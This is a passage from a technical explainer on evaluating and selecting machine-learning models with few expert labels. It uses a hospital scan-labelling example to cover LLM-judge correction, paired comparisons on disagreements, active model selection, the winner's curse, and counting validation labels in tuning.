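Another way to correct a judge is to estimate how often it accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones, then solve for the model's accuracy, as in the earlier calculation of how common the disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses trusted labels to measure these two rates. The method improves on human labels alone only for some combinations of the judge's error rates and the model's accuracy, so it still needs a good judge.

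### Judges in expert work

How many labels a judge saves depends on what it is judging. Kim cites a 2026 study of 21 aspects of empathic communication, in which agreement between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to Arawjo, a judge becomes worthwhile at a ρ² of about 0.4, which corresponds to an agreement of roughly 0.6 on this scale. Below a ρ² of 0.2, or an agreement of about 0.43, it is not worth using. The same LLM could therefore save many labels on one aspect of a conversation and none on another.

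Evaluators can send more of the human reviews to questions where the judge is weak. In Kim's calculations, this saves up to 12.9% of the reviews when ρ² is 0.8 for one group of questions and 0.1 for another, but only about 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

*EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI models on decisions that European executives face, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess open-ended answers. The researchers tried one LLM judge, which showed biases already known from other work. They also warn that each new model produces new answers for experts to grade, and that the same experts may no longer be available. The hospital can reuse its test labels, because a diagnosis remains valid for any later model.

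Before using a judge, the hospital should estimate the correlation on its own scans. It can use one set of specialist labels to adjust the judge's instructions, but it needs a separate random set for the correction, just as test labels must be separate from validation labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for the correction and sets a minimum of 15. But 20 can be too few for the usual formulas. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate had a rate of 10% to 12% with 20 labels.

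### Where human labels are still needed

Cheap labels from a model are more useful for training than for testing. If an LLM mislabels some training scans, the resulting model may be worse, but researchers can measure how much worse with a trusted test set. If the LLM also mislabels the test scans, the test won't reveal the mistake. This is why *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* can recommend LLMs for training labels but people for evaluation. Its LLM labels beat human ones only when the researchers split the task into the same two questions they had asked people, and they needed human test labels to discover this.

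If an LLM could label the hospital's training scans well enough, the hospital could use nearly all of its specialist labels for evaluation. It might use 200 to choose an LLM and its instructions, and 800 to test the finished model. If the finished model were 90% accurate, the 800 labels alone would give a margin of error of 2.1 points. Adding a judge with a correlation of 0.7 would reduce this to 1.5 points.

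The judge should not be the LLM that labelled the training scans. A model trained on that LLM's labels tends to learn its mistakes, and the LLM would mark those mistakes as correct. If the model matched the LLM on every scan, the LLM would give it a score of 100%. The trusted labels would correct this score, but using the judge would not reduce the number of trusted labels needed.

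## Choosing between finished models with few labels

Suppose the hospital has two finished models and wants to use the better one. If it tests both on the same scans, it can usually find the better model with far fewer labels than it would need to measure either model's accuracy. When the models give the same answer for a scan, they are either both right or both wrong, so that scan cannot change the difference between their accuracies. The specialist only has to label the scans on which the models disagree.

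### Two models that disagree on one scan in ten

Suppose model A is right on 90% of scans, model B is right on 88%, and they disagree on 10%. Every scan is either diseased or healthy, so exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. The 2-point difference in accuracy means that only model A is right on 6% of all scans and only model B is right on 4%.

To plan the comparison, give each scan a score of +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the accuracy difference δ. If the models disagree on a share d of the scans, the variance of the score is d − δ². The number of shared scans the hospital needs is then

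n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (d − δ²)/δ²

The 1.96 limits the chance of falsely detecting a difference between equally good models to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. For the hospital's models, n is about 1,950 scans. The models disagree on only about 195 of them, so the specialist labels only those.

If the hospital instead drew a separate random test set for each model, the variance in the formula would be the sum of the two models' variances, 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.196. Each model would need about 3,800 labels. The total would be nearly 40 times what the paired comparison needs, and far beyond the hospital's budget.

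The hospital can run both models on the whole archive and draw its 195 scans at random from the roughly 2,000 disagreements. If A is right on 117 of them, or 60%, the 95% Wilson interval for A's share of the disagreements runs from 53.0% to 66.6%. A share w corresponds to an accuracy difference of d(2w − 1), so A is between 0.6 and 3.3 points more accurate than B.

The number of labels needed grows with the square of d/δ. If the models still disagreed on 10% of scans but differed by only 1 point, the hospital would need nearly 800 labels. It might then reasonably decide to use either model.

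Public rankings of language models also use shared questions, but many have too few to reliably detect the differences they display. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of models from one leaderboard. Accounting for both models answering the same questions reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, for 11 of the 40 pairs, the benchmark had too few questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one displayed.

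Kotawala also warns of an easy mistake with standard sample-size calculators. Many of them give the number of points for each of two separate test sets, and users may try to adjust this for pairing by multiplying it by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. For models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 shared points with three of the five tools Kotawala tried, but the correct number is 1,028. The shortcut includes the variance of only one model's score, while the difference between two scores contains the variance of both.

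### Measuring the winner as well

Although the 195 labels show which model is better, they don't show whether either is good, because the result would be the same if both models were wrong on every scan where they agree.

Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, tried to fill this gap with an assumption. They work for Medtronic, a medical device company, and wanted to replace a model that checks whether an implanted heart monitor has correctly detected an irregular rhythm. The old and new models disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those 307. To estimate the new model's specificity (the share of false detections it correctly rejects), they took the old model's specificity from an earlier study, 72.7%, and added the improvement they had found on the disagreements, which gave 87.5%.

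They then had experts label every recording in a second set, from other patients. The new model's specificity there was 88.9%, close to the estimate, but the old model's was 81.4%, almost 9 points above the assumed figure. Any error in the assumed figure shifts the estimate by the same amount, so starting from 81.4% would have given 96.2%. The improvement was 14.8 points in the first set and 7.5 in the second. The close match for the new model therefore seems partly due to luck.

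The hospital can avoid the assumption by also labelling some of the scans on which its models agree. This is stratified sampling with two strata:

accuracy of A = 0.9 × (share right where the models agree) + 0.1 × (share right where they disagree)

In the example, A is right on 93.3% of the agreements and 60% of the disagreements, so its overall accuracy is 90%. The hospital already has 195 labels from the disagreements. About 80 random labels from the agreements would bring the margin of error for A's accuracy down to 5 points, whereas a test from scratch would need 139 labels. The hospital could then choose between the models and measure the winner's accuracy with about 275 labels in total.

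### When scans on which the models agree can decide the winner

The hospital might have reasons besides accuracy to prefer a model. For example, it might let its model decide the scans on which it is most confident and send the others to the specialist. It would then want a model that has low confidence when it is wrong. One measure of this is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. To calculate it, we accept the model's answers one at a time, starting with the most confident, and after each one divide the number of mistakes accepted so far by the total number of scans. AUGRC is the average of these fractions, so mistakes made with high confidence count for more, and a lower value is better.

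In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) shows why examples on which two models agree can still affect the comparison when the score depends on confidence. Suppose both models call two scans healthy, but A is more confident about the first scan and B about the second. If only the first scan is diseased, A is wrong on its more confident prediction, so B wins. If only the second is diseased, A wins. The two models have the same accuracy in both cases.

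To find out how many labels such a choice needs, Kuboyama looks for a certificate, a set of labels that fixes the winner whatever the remaining labels turn out to be. The tester writes the difference between two models' scores as a sum with one term for each point, then works out the lowest and highest values it could still take. In one of Kuboyama's examples, the difference (A's score minus B's, on a convenient scale) is

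2y₁ − 2y₂ − 4y₃ + 4y₄

where each label y is 0 or 1. The tester reads the labels with the largest coefficients first:

| Labels read so far | Possible range of the difference |
|---|---|
| None | −6 to 6 |
| y₃ = 0 | −2 to 6 |
| y₃ = 0, y₄ = 0 | −2 to 2 |
| y₃ = 0, y₄ = 0, y₁ = 1 | 0 to 2 |
| All four, with y₂ = 0 | 2 |

B wins if the difference is above zero, and A wins ties, so the tester needs all four labels to be certain that B has won. The labels y₁, y₂ and y₃ would have been enough, because y₄ could only have increased B's lead, but the tester could not have known this before reading the labels.

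Kuboyama compared sets of four or eight models 108 times across nine datasets. Labels for all the points on which any models disagreed, 21% of the points on average, were always enough to settle the choice by accuracy but never by AUGRC. Even with hindsight, the smallest set of labels that settled the choice by AUGRC contained an average of 56% to 57% of them. Without hindsight, settling it took about 80% of the labels with the best of seven ways of ordering the points, and 95% with a random order.

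The predictions and confidence rankings can also show in advance that a labelling budget is too small. Kuboyama counts how many labels the tester would need even if every label were as useful as possible. In 96 of the 108 comparisons, this was more than 20% of the points.

Kuboyama found similar shares when comparing three ways of computing confidence for the same image classifier, where all three had identical predictions. Across ten tests, each with 10,000 images, finding the best method took 68% to 91% of the labels. Accepting any method whose AUGRC was within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to between 50% and 67%.

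These figures are so high partly because a certificate must rule out any chance of error. Certainty also takes many labels when the models are compared on accuracy. If the hospital's two models disagree on 2,000 scans and A is right on 1,200 of them, the hospital would have to label about 1,670 disagreements in random order to be certain that B could not catch up, whereas the statistical comparison needed 195. The hospital cannot afford enough labels for a certificate, but it can still estimate the difference in AUGRC from a random sample, as long as the sample includes scans on which the models agree.

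Agreements also matter for F1, a common measure when one class is rare. F1 is twice the number of diseased scans that a model finds, divided by the number of diseased scans plus the number of scans the model flags. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten points, which could be scans. Model A flags three scans that model B does not, and one of the three is diseased. Both models flag another three scans, and neither flags the last four. Suppose the hospital also knows that four of the ten scans are diseased, so that three diseased scans are still to be found among the agreements:

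| Where the other three diseased scans are | F1 of model A | F1 of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Among the four that neither model flags | 0.20 | 0 |
| Among the three that both models flag | 0.80 | 0.86 |

B is more accurate in both cases, but which model has the higher F1 depends on labels that the hospital has not bought, unless both models flag the same number of scans. Their F1 scores then have the same denominator, so the labels for the scans they disagree on are enough to rank them.

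F1 still needs far fewer extra labels than AUGRC. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues compared 3,200 pairs of models on batches of 500 points, where the two models disagreed on about 55 points on average. Finding which model had the higher F1 took an average of 121 labels. Allowing the chosen model's F1 to be up to 0.01 below the other's reduced this to 75, and in 79% of cases labelling the disagreements alone was enough. This is probably because the scans on which the models agree affect F1 only through how many diseased scans both models flag and how many neither flags, whereas each scan has its own weight in AUGRC.

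### Finding the best of many models

Dozens of models may all agree on only a few scans, so labelling just the scans on which they disagree saves little. Active model selection, unlike active testing, is designed to choose the scans whose labels best distinguish between the models that could still be the best.

*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) starts by giving every model the same probability of being the best. After each label, the method multiplies each model's probability by 1 − ε if the model was right and by ε if it was wrong, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the hospital has four models and sets ε to 0.4. If two models call a scan diseased, two call it healthy, and the specialist finds disease, the probabilities of the first two rise from 25% to 30% each and those of the other two fall to 20% each. A scan on which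 all four agree would leave the probabilities unchanged. The method always selects the example whose label should, on average, leave the least uncertainty about which model is best.

The value of ε controls how quickly the method settles on a model. At 0.1, one correct answer multiplies a model's odds by nine relative to a model that was wrong, and Okanovic and colleagues found that this could make the method settle too early. They choose ε without buying labels, by treating the models' most common answer as the true label and checking which value works best.

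In trials with over 1,500 models in 18 collections, the method needed up to 94% fewer labels than its strongest rival to find the best model every time. For finding a model within 1 percentage point of the best, the median saving was 43%. The method needed more labels than the strongest rival in three collections, including 24% more in one where the data had changed since training.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces CODA, a method that uses more of the information in the models' predictions. CODA estimates how often each model confuses each class with each other class. It starts with the models' combined vote as a rough guide to the true labels, then corrects its estimates as real labels arrive. In more than half of the tests on 26 tasks, CODA found a model within 1 point of the best with fewer than 25 labels, and in over 80% it needed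 fewer than 100.

Kay and colleagues scored each method by its regret, the accuracy gap between its current choice and the best model, added up over the first 100 labels. CODA had the lowest regret on 18 of the 26 tasks, but did worse than random sampling on four. Its worst result was on a test of whether sentences are grammatical, where one class was much more common than the other. CODA underestimated this imbalance and chose a model that gave the same answer for every sentence. The same error could leave a hospital looking for a rare disease with a model that calls every scan healthy. On the only medical task, finding tumours in images of tissue, CODA's regret was 65% higher than that of random sampling. Okanovic and colleagues' method also did worse than random sampling on that task, and on seven others.

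Language models add a difficulty, because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, therefore replace right and wrong with a similarity score s. For each question q, they compute

Σ_j Σ_k p_j p_k s(f_j(q), f_k(q))

where p_j is the current probability that model j is the best and f_j(q) is its answer. They ask a person to write or check the reference answer for the question with the lowest total, which is the one on which the likely winners differ most. Models whose answers resemble the reference then gain probability.

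The researchers tested the method on 23 datasets with 156 models. It needed between 15% and 82% fewer labels than the strongest rival on each dataset to find the best model every time. But those figures describe the end of the search, and a project with few labels may have to stop early. On a set of school mathematics problems, when the method had enough labels to find the best model in 70% of trials, its choice in the worst 5% of trials scored at least 14.4% below the best model. With the same number of labels, the figure for random sampling was 2.4%. The method also has no rule for when to stop.

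All these methods require the whole pool to be available at the start. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) handles questions that arrive one by one, as new scans would in a hospital. Its method decides at random whether to buy each label, and is more likely to buy when the models' answers differ and it is still unclear which model is best. It weights the losses as in Poisson sampling. Across ten datasets, it needed up to 72% fewer labels than the best alternative.

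The hospital has little reason to use active selection for two or three models, since a random sample of their disagreements is simpler and comes with a confidence interval. It is more attractive for dozens of models, if accuracy is the right measure and neither class is rare. When Kuboyama used the query order of Okanovic and colleagues to find certificates for AUGRC, the search needed about 95% of the labels, no fewer than with a random order.

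### The winner's inflated score

Suppose the hospital tests 20 models on the same 400 random scans, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 90%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.5 points, so some models will score above 90% and others below it. The hospital picks the model with the highest score. If the 20 scores were independent, the highest would be 92.8% on average, which is 1.87 standard errors too high. Models tested on the same scans tend to succeed and fail together, which reduces the overestimate. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the expected highest score is 92.0%, or 2 points too high.

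When a hospital picks the model with the best validation score, luck makes that score slightly too good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The usual confidence interval does not allow for it, because it is calculated as if the hospital had chosen the model before the test.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this bias on 14 public benchmarks for language models. They chose the winner on a random half of the tasks and tested it again on the other half. The gap between its two scores averaged 2.4 points. The bias is smaller on a full benchmark because, like the standard error, it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimate that the top score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

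Xu and colleagues also offer a correction that needs no new labels. They repeatedly draw a smaller random set of tasks from the benchmark, rank the models again, and record how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They estimate the bias as the average excess, scaled down to allow for the smaller sets. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 1.4 points to 0.2 in simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores, and reduced the average gap in the split-half test from 2.4 points to 0.7.

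The hospital can remove the bias completely by drawing new random scans after it has chosen its winner, having the specialist label them, and reporting the accuracy on those scans alone. For a margin of 5 points, this takes the usual 139 labels, however many models competed. After active model selection, the hospital also needs these fresh labels to avoid selection bias, because the method favours scans on which the models disagree.

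The bias is much smaller in the earlier comparison of two models, where the hospital reuses the 195 disagreement labels to measure the winner. Luck can favour one model over the other only on the 10% of scans where they disagree. Even if the models were equally good, the winner's measured accuracy would be about 0.3 points too high on average, which is small compared with a 5-point margin.

If the winner of the 20-model contest scores badly on the fresh labels, the hospital may be tempted to try the runner-up on the same scans. Doing so would turn those labels into validation labels, and the hospital would need another test set for the model it finally picked.

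## Tuning hyperparameters when validation labels count

Choosing hyperparameters also means choosing between models, because each learning rate the hospital tries produces a different model. The hospital needs validation labels to see which works best. Researchers who study learning from few labels often tune their methods on a large validation set but report only the number of training labels. This favours methods that need a lot of tuning.

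Suppose a new method reaches an error rate of 10% with 300 training labels, but finding the right settings takes 400 validation labels. A plain method with standard settings reaches the same error rate with 400 training labels, as on the learning curve invented earlier. A paper that counts only training labels would report a saving of 25%. But the hospital would have to buy 700 labels for the new method and 400 for the plain one.

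### An early experiment with small validation sets

In 2018, Oliver and colleagues examined this problem in semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. One method, pseudo-labelling, treats the model's own confident predictions as labels. Other methods train the model to give the same answer when an image changes slightly. They used 1,000 labelled photographs of house numbers for training and tuned each method with 1,000 trials of an automatic search. Following common practice, they scored the settings on the full validation set of about 7,000 photographs. The tuned semi-supervised methods had error rates between 5.4% and 7.6%, compared with 12.8% for a model trained on the labelled photographs alone.

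The researchers then checked whether they could have distinguished the semi-supervised methods with a smaller validation set. They drew ten random validation sets of each size and scored the trained models on them. They could separate some of the methods with 1,000 validation labels, but with 100, a tenth the size of the training set, the scores varied too much to separate any.

Oliver and colleagues also compared each method with another, the Π-model, on the same validation photographs, because a paired comparison is more precise. With 100 labels, the measured differences still varied by more than the true differences between the methods.

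Mean Teacher, another of the methods, was 1.5 points more accurate than the Π-model. If exactly one of the two was right on 6% of the photographs, the standard error of the measured difference would be roughly 2.4 points with 100 labels, which is more than the difference itself, and 0.8 points with 1,000. This paired comparison is better evidence than the paper's Hoeffding calculation, which concerns the accuracy of a single model. Tuning is at least as hard as comparing methods, because two settings of one method often differ less in accuracy than two methods do.

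Oliver and colleagues also found that unequal tuning can exaggerate a gain. An earlier paper had reported that the Π-model reduced the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 12.4% with 4,000 training labels. When Oliver and colleagues gave the plain model as many tuning trials as the Π-model, the Π-model reduced the error only from 20.3% to 16.4%. The two studies used different networks and training procedures, so tuning explains only part of the gap. But someone who read only the earlier paper could have credited the unlabelled images with a gain that a better-tuned plain model would also have achieved.

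Few later papers on semi-supervised learning seem to have reduced their validation sets to a realistic size. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2020) write in *DMT* that most methods still use 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for validation. They used 200 for their own method, which trains two models to label images for each other and gives less weight to images on which the models disagree.

With so few validation labels, Feng and colleagues kept the number of choices small. They took the learning rate and several other settings from an earlier method, gave two of their own hyperparameters the same value, and varied the strength of the image distortions at random instead of tuning it. Their method was more accurate than the earlier one by 0.9 points with 1,000 training labels and by 0.2 points with 4,000. They could measure such small gains only because the test set had 10,000 images. With 200 test labels,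 the margin of error at 94% accuracy would be 3.3 points.

### The same omission in other fields

In few-shot learning, a language model gets only a handful of labelled examples, often in its prompt. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) points out that researchers had used many more labelled examples to choose the wording of the prompt and the hyperparameters. Without those extra examples, choosing by cross-validation was only slightly better than choosing at random, and much worse than choosing with a separate validation set. The paper concludes that earlier work had significantly overestimated what language models can learn from a few examples.

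Weak supervision has a similar problem. It trains models on cheap labels that contain many mistakes, such as those from a keyword search. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) found that methods designed to cope with these mistakes depended on correct validation labels. Training on those correct labels instead removed most of the methods' advantage, even with only five per class. A hospital that took its training labels from old radiology reports should therefore compare any such method with a plain model that also trains on the specialist's validation labels.

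### Why a project cannot test selection rules first

Lüth and colleagues describe a further difficulty for active learning, the validation paradox. Two learning rates can be compared using the same labeled training scans, but each selection rule chooses its own scans to label. If the hospital started with 100 random scans and let each of five rules choose 300 more, it might need 1,600 training labels to compare them, plus labels for validation. Comparing even two rules could take 700 training labels.

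Lüth and colleagues conclude that a project has to rely on evidence from other tasks. They therefore developed their experiments on three datasets of everyday images, then tried the same selection rules on images of skin lesions and traffic. On the traffic images, two of the rules did worse than random sampling in some settings. The researchers write that nobody could have predicted these failures from the first three datasets.

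They recommend the BADGE rule, which looks for points that are both uncertain and different from each other, and describe it as never worse than random sampling. In their detailed results, however, BADGE averaged 0.320 over the learning curve on the skin lesions with the smallest budget and no pretraining, compared with 0.338 for random sampling. The experiment had only three runs, so this gap could easily be due to chance, but the result does not show that BADGE is safe for a medical project with few labels.

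### Where validation labels come from in practice

Rauch, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *ActiveGLAE*, reviewed how researchers handle validation when they use active learning to train language models. They found three practices:

| Practice | Effect on the label budget |
|---|---|
| Assume that some or all of the dataset's validation labels are available | The validation labels are free and stay outside the count |
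| Draw a validation set from the labels already bought | The total stays the same, but fewer labels are left for training |
| Use no validation set and fix the settings beforehand | All the labels can go into training |

Only the last two are realistic for the hospital. If active learning chose the scans that are already labelled, a validation set drawn from them would favour settings that suit hard scans. The hospital should therefore draw its validation scans at random before active learning begins.

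Rauch and colleagues used no validation set for their benchmark of ten text-classification tasks. They trained each model for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training data) and used the same settings for every dataset. They also report results for several combinations of settings to show how much the choice matters. Fixed settings are plausible for these language models because researchers already agree on a narrow range. Most train for 3 to 15 epochs with a learning rate between 0.00002 and 0.00005.

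### The validation set in a realistic framework

Lüth and colleagues designed their framework to make research on active learning more realistic, but they do not count the validation set toward the label budget. In their smallest experiment on skin lesions, they started with 40 training labels and ended with 400, which they call the final budget. They used another 200 labels for validation, which brings the total to 600. In most experiments, they also used the validation labels after each round to choose which epoch's model to keep, so they needed these labels throughout.

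The researchers acknowledge that such a validation set may be "larger than practically desirable". They justify its size by citing Oliver and colleagues, who showed that small validation sets are unreliable. But Oliver and colleagues also warned against tuning on unrealistically large ones. A project with few labels faces both problems, and a larger validation set solves only the first.

Counting the validation labels also weakens one of the main results of Lüth and colleagues, who estimate that good tuning is worth about five times as many training labels. Their tuned model classified 44% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after training on 200 labels, while an earlier study had needed 1,000 to reach about the same accuracy. Including their 250 validation labels raises their total to 450, which reduces the factor from 5 to 2.2.

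That comparison also uses one of the weakest earlier results. Another study, with a different network, had reached about 57% with 1,000 labels. Lüth and colleagues' tuned model reached 61% with 500 training labels, or 750 including validation. Tuning probably did help, but differences between the studies make it hard to say how many labels it saved.

Their search was small enough for the hospital to copy. It covered eight combinations of settings, made up of two learning rates, two strengths of weight decay (a penalty that keeps the network's parameters small) and two levels of image distortion. For networks trained from scratch, they chose the same combination in 13 of 15 cases, and both exceptions were on the traffic pictures. A fixed default would therefore have matched their choice almost every time, although Lüth and colleagues stress that the best settings changed between datasets.

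For networks pretrained on unlabelled images, the search chose different settings more often, but the researchers describe performance as "remarkably stable" across the settings they tried, so copying one combination would probably have reduced performance only slightly here too.

### A study of 4.6 million active-learning settings

In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) use "hyperparameter" to mean any choice in the design of an active-learning experiment. They did not vary settings such as the learning rate. They combined 92 datasets, 5 ways of splitting each into training and test data, 20 sets of starting labels, 28 implementations of selection rules, 6 batch sizes and 3 types of model. Running the resulting 4,636,800 combinations took about 3.6 million hours of processor time.

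The dataset had a large effect on the results, as did the way the researchers summarised a learning curve, for example by its last value or by its average. The software mattered more than they had expected. Two implementations of the selection rule QUIRE gave results with a correlation of only 0.45, and different rules from the same software package often behaved more alike than the same rule from different packages.

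The choice of starting labels and of the training-test split had little effect on the overall ranking of the selection rules. Both could still matter for a single project, because the study averaged over many other choices. Gonsior and colleagues conclude that the type of model changes the results only slightly, but two of their three types produced noticeably different rankings of the rules.

Only rules based on the margin did better than random sampling overall. Margin sampling picks the points with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. With two classes, such as diseased and healthy, it ranks scans in the same order as the uncertainty sampling described at the start. No rule did well on every dataset, and on most datasets the rules differed by less than 1 percent.

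The hospital therefore has little to gain from tuning its selection rule, and it could not tune the rule reliably anyway. Detecting a difference of 1 percentage point between two models that disagree on 10% of scans takes about 7,800 scans, by the calculation in the previous section. Even if the specialist labels only the scans on which the models disagree, she must label nearly 800. A small pilot or a single published comparison is also weak evidence. When Gonsior and colleagues drew random subsets of their results, the rankings of the rules in subsets with fewer than about 2,000 combinations could be very different from the ranking in the whole study.

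A hospital that cannot tune could choose margin sampling from an established software package, or label scans at random. The study can't show which would be better for medical images. It used small, fast models on datasets with at most 20,000 examples, and it gave a score of zero to runs that failed or took too long, which lowered the scores of slow rules.

### Using settings from other tasks

Suppose the hospital reserves 300 of its 1,000 labels for testing and has 700 left for training and tuning. It can avoid using any of the 700 for validation by reusing settings that worked on other tasks, preferably with a similar model, type of image and number of labels. The specialist can then label training scans instead.

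Pretrained models suit this option. Oliver and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned it on 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels without tuning any hyperparameters for the purpose. Its error rate was 12.1%, compared with 13.1% for the best semi-supervised method. When they removed the ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10, the error rate rose only to 12.9%. But the approach did not work convincingly on the house numbers, which look very different from ImageNet photographs.

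Copying settings is riskier when a method is sensitive to them. Lüth and colleagues tried four combinations of learning rate and weight decay for FixMatch, a semi-supervised method, on the skin lesions. With 40 training labels, accuracy averaged over the eight classes ranged from 14%, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing, to 31%.

Some failures are visible without validation labels. The training loss may stay high, the model may give almost every scan the same diagnosis, or several training runs may produce very different predictions. Other failures are harder to notice. On the skin lesions, the settings that Lüth and colleagues had chosen with 800 training labels no longer worked well with 7,200. A lower learning rate raised the average accuracy from 52.6% to 55.6%. The researchers noticed a dip in the learning curve, but a project without validation labels could not plot one.

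### A small search on validation labels

The hospital can guard against a bad default with a small validation set. It might label 100 random scans for validation and try the eight combinations that Lüth and colleagues used, starting from the default. These labels count towards the 700, so 600 remain for training.

The table shows how often the hospital would choose the worse of two settings, if it always took the one with the higher validation score:

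| Accuracy with the two settings | Scans on which the two models disagree | Chance of choosing the worse setting |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 90% and 89% | 7% | About 35% |

One hundred labels are therefore enough to reject a very bad setting but not to find the best of several good ones. When the leading settings are within a few points of each other, the hospital should keep the default. It also shouldn't use the winning setting's validation score as an estimate of accuracy, because of the winner's curse.

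Once the hospital has chosen its settings, it can train the final model on all 700 scans, including the 100 it used for validation. It then has no validation set to decide when to stop training, so it should fix the number of epochs in advance or use the number that worked in the search. The remaining drawback is that the hospital has to draw the 100 validation scans at random, when active learning might have chosen more useful ones.

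A search has failed if the best setting changes when the hospital repeats the training with a different random seed. If the best learning rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the range was probably too narrow. Adding many more settings is not a good fix, because the more settings the hospital tries, the more likely it is that one scores best by luck.

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation lets the hospital use all 700 labels for both training and tuning. With five folds and eight settings, it would train 40 models, then a final one on all 700 scans. If two settings differed by 1 point and their models disagreed on 7% of scans, the chance of choosing the worse setting would fall from about 35% to roughly 16%. The true chance would be somewhat higher because the models in different folds share much of their training data.

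This option suits a hospital that labels its scans at random and uses a model that is quick to train. Oliver and colleagues warn that cross-validation may still be too imprecise and that it multiplies the computation needed. *True Few-Shot Learning* gives a stronger warning, but its results concern far fewer labels than the hospital has.

To check the result, the hospital can divide the scans into new folds and repeat the procedure. If a different setting scores best each time, the labels cannot tell the leading settings apart, and the default is as good a choice as any. This check will not reveal the bias that active learning causes, because the same wrong setting could score best every time. Lüth and colleagues suggest that cross-validation might reduce the need for a large validation set in active learning, but they do not say how to combine it with active learning.

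### Criteria that need no labels

Some methods use properties of the model itself instead of validation labels. Rauch and colleagues cite a rule for deciding when to stop training a language model based on how smoothly its internal representations change between layers. The hospital could therefore train on all its available labels and use such a rule to choose the number of epochs.

Kirsch and Gal (2021), in *PowerEvaluationBALD*, avoid validation labels for another purpose, which is to choose training points. Their starting point is the active-learning rule BALD, which takes no account of whether the points it picks resemble the data on which the model will have to work. The new rule gives point x the score

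score(x) = BALD(x, after training on T) − BALD(x, after training on T and E)

where T is the labelled training set and E is an evaluation set that represents those data. A scan gets a high score if the model is uncertain about it now but would be much less uncertain after also learning from E. This tends to happen when E contains many similar scans. A strange scan that resembles nothing in E would remain uncertain, so its score would be lower.

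For E, Kirsch and Gal use the unlabelled pool, with the current model's predictions in place of labels. They reject the obvious alternative, a labelled validation set, because its labels would have to count towards the total, which would "severely handicap" the method in a fair comparison. The "power" version draws points at random, with probabilities proportional to a power of their scores, so that a batch is less likely to contain near-duplicates.

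The method did better than an established rule, BatchBALD, but Kirsch and Gal tested it on only one dataset, made of duplicated handwritten digits. The method also cannot choose a learning rate, so it does not replace a validation set for tuning.

Any criterion of this kind can reward a model for being confident or consistent when it is wrong. For example, a model that calls every scan healthy is perfectly consistent. The criterion has failed if it picks such a model, or one that finds disease far more often than specialists usually do. The hospital can use a label-free criterion to choose between settings that did equally well on a few validation labels, but should not rely on it alone.

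### Putting every label into training

Finally, the hospital could skip tuning and use all 700 labels for training. On the invented learning curve, training on 700 scans instead of 600 lowers the error rate from 9.1% to 8.8%. This gain is small if tuning with 100 validation labels would find a setting that is several percentage points better. The hospital can also get most of the gain after tuning, by retraining with the validation scans included.

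Skipping validation makes more sense when a project has only a few dozen labels. A validation set of 20 scans would reveal only very large differences between settings, while 20 more training scans might noticeably improve the model. Skipping validation also makes sense when the alternative is a complicated method that needs tuning to work, as in the weak-supervision experiments. The project should then use a simple pretrained model with standard settings.

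The warning signs are the same as for any copied settings. If they appear, the project should move some of its randomly chosen training labels to validation. The hospital's 700 labels are enough to avoid this risk. It should start with a pretrained model and its usual settings, compare them with a few alternatives on 100 random scans, and change the settings only if an alternative is clearly better.

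## Judging a deployed model with few expert labels

Suppose the hospital has used 600 labels for training, 100 for validation and 300 for a random test, and the model got 270 of the 300 test scans right. Its measured accuracy is 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 86.1% to 92.9%. This estimate may be precise enough to decide whether to use the model, but it is an average over all patients and gives a harmless error the same weight as a missed tumour. It also applies only to the kind of scans the hospital had at the time of the test.

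### Accuracy in subgroups

Suppose 5% of the scans are of children, so the test contains about 15 of them. If the model is right on 90% of children's scans, the margin of error for that group is 1.96√(0.9 × 0.1/15), or 15 points. With 13 of the 15 right, the Wilson interval runs from 62% to 96%. Poor accuracy in such a small group hardly changes the overall figure. A model that is right on 60% of children's scans and 91.6% of adults' scans is right on 90% overall.

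Published tests have the same difficulty. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) measured a heart-ultrasound model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on each class. The confidence interval was 21.1 points wide for white patients. For other groups it was between 66.6 and 100 points wide, and a 100-point interval includes every possible score.

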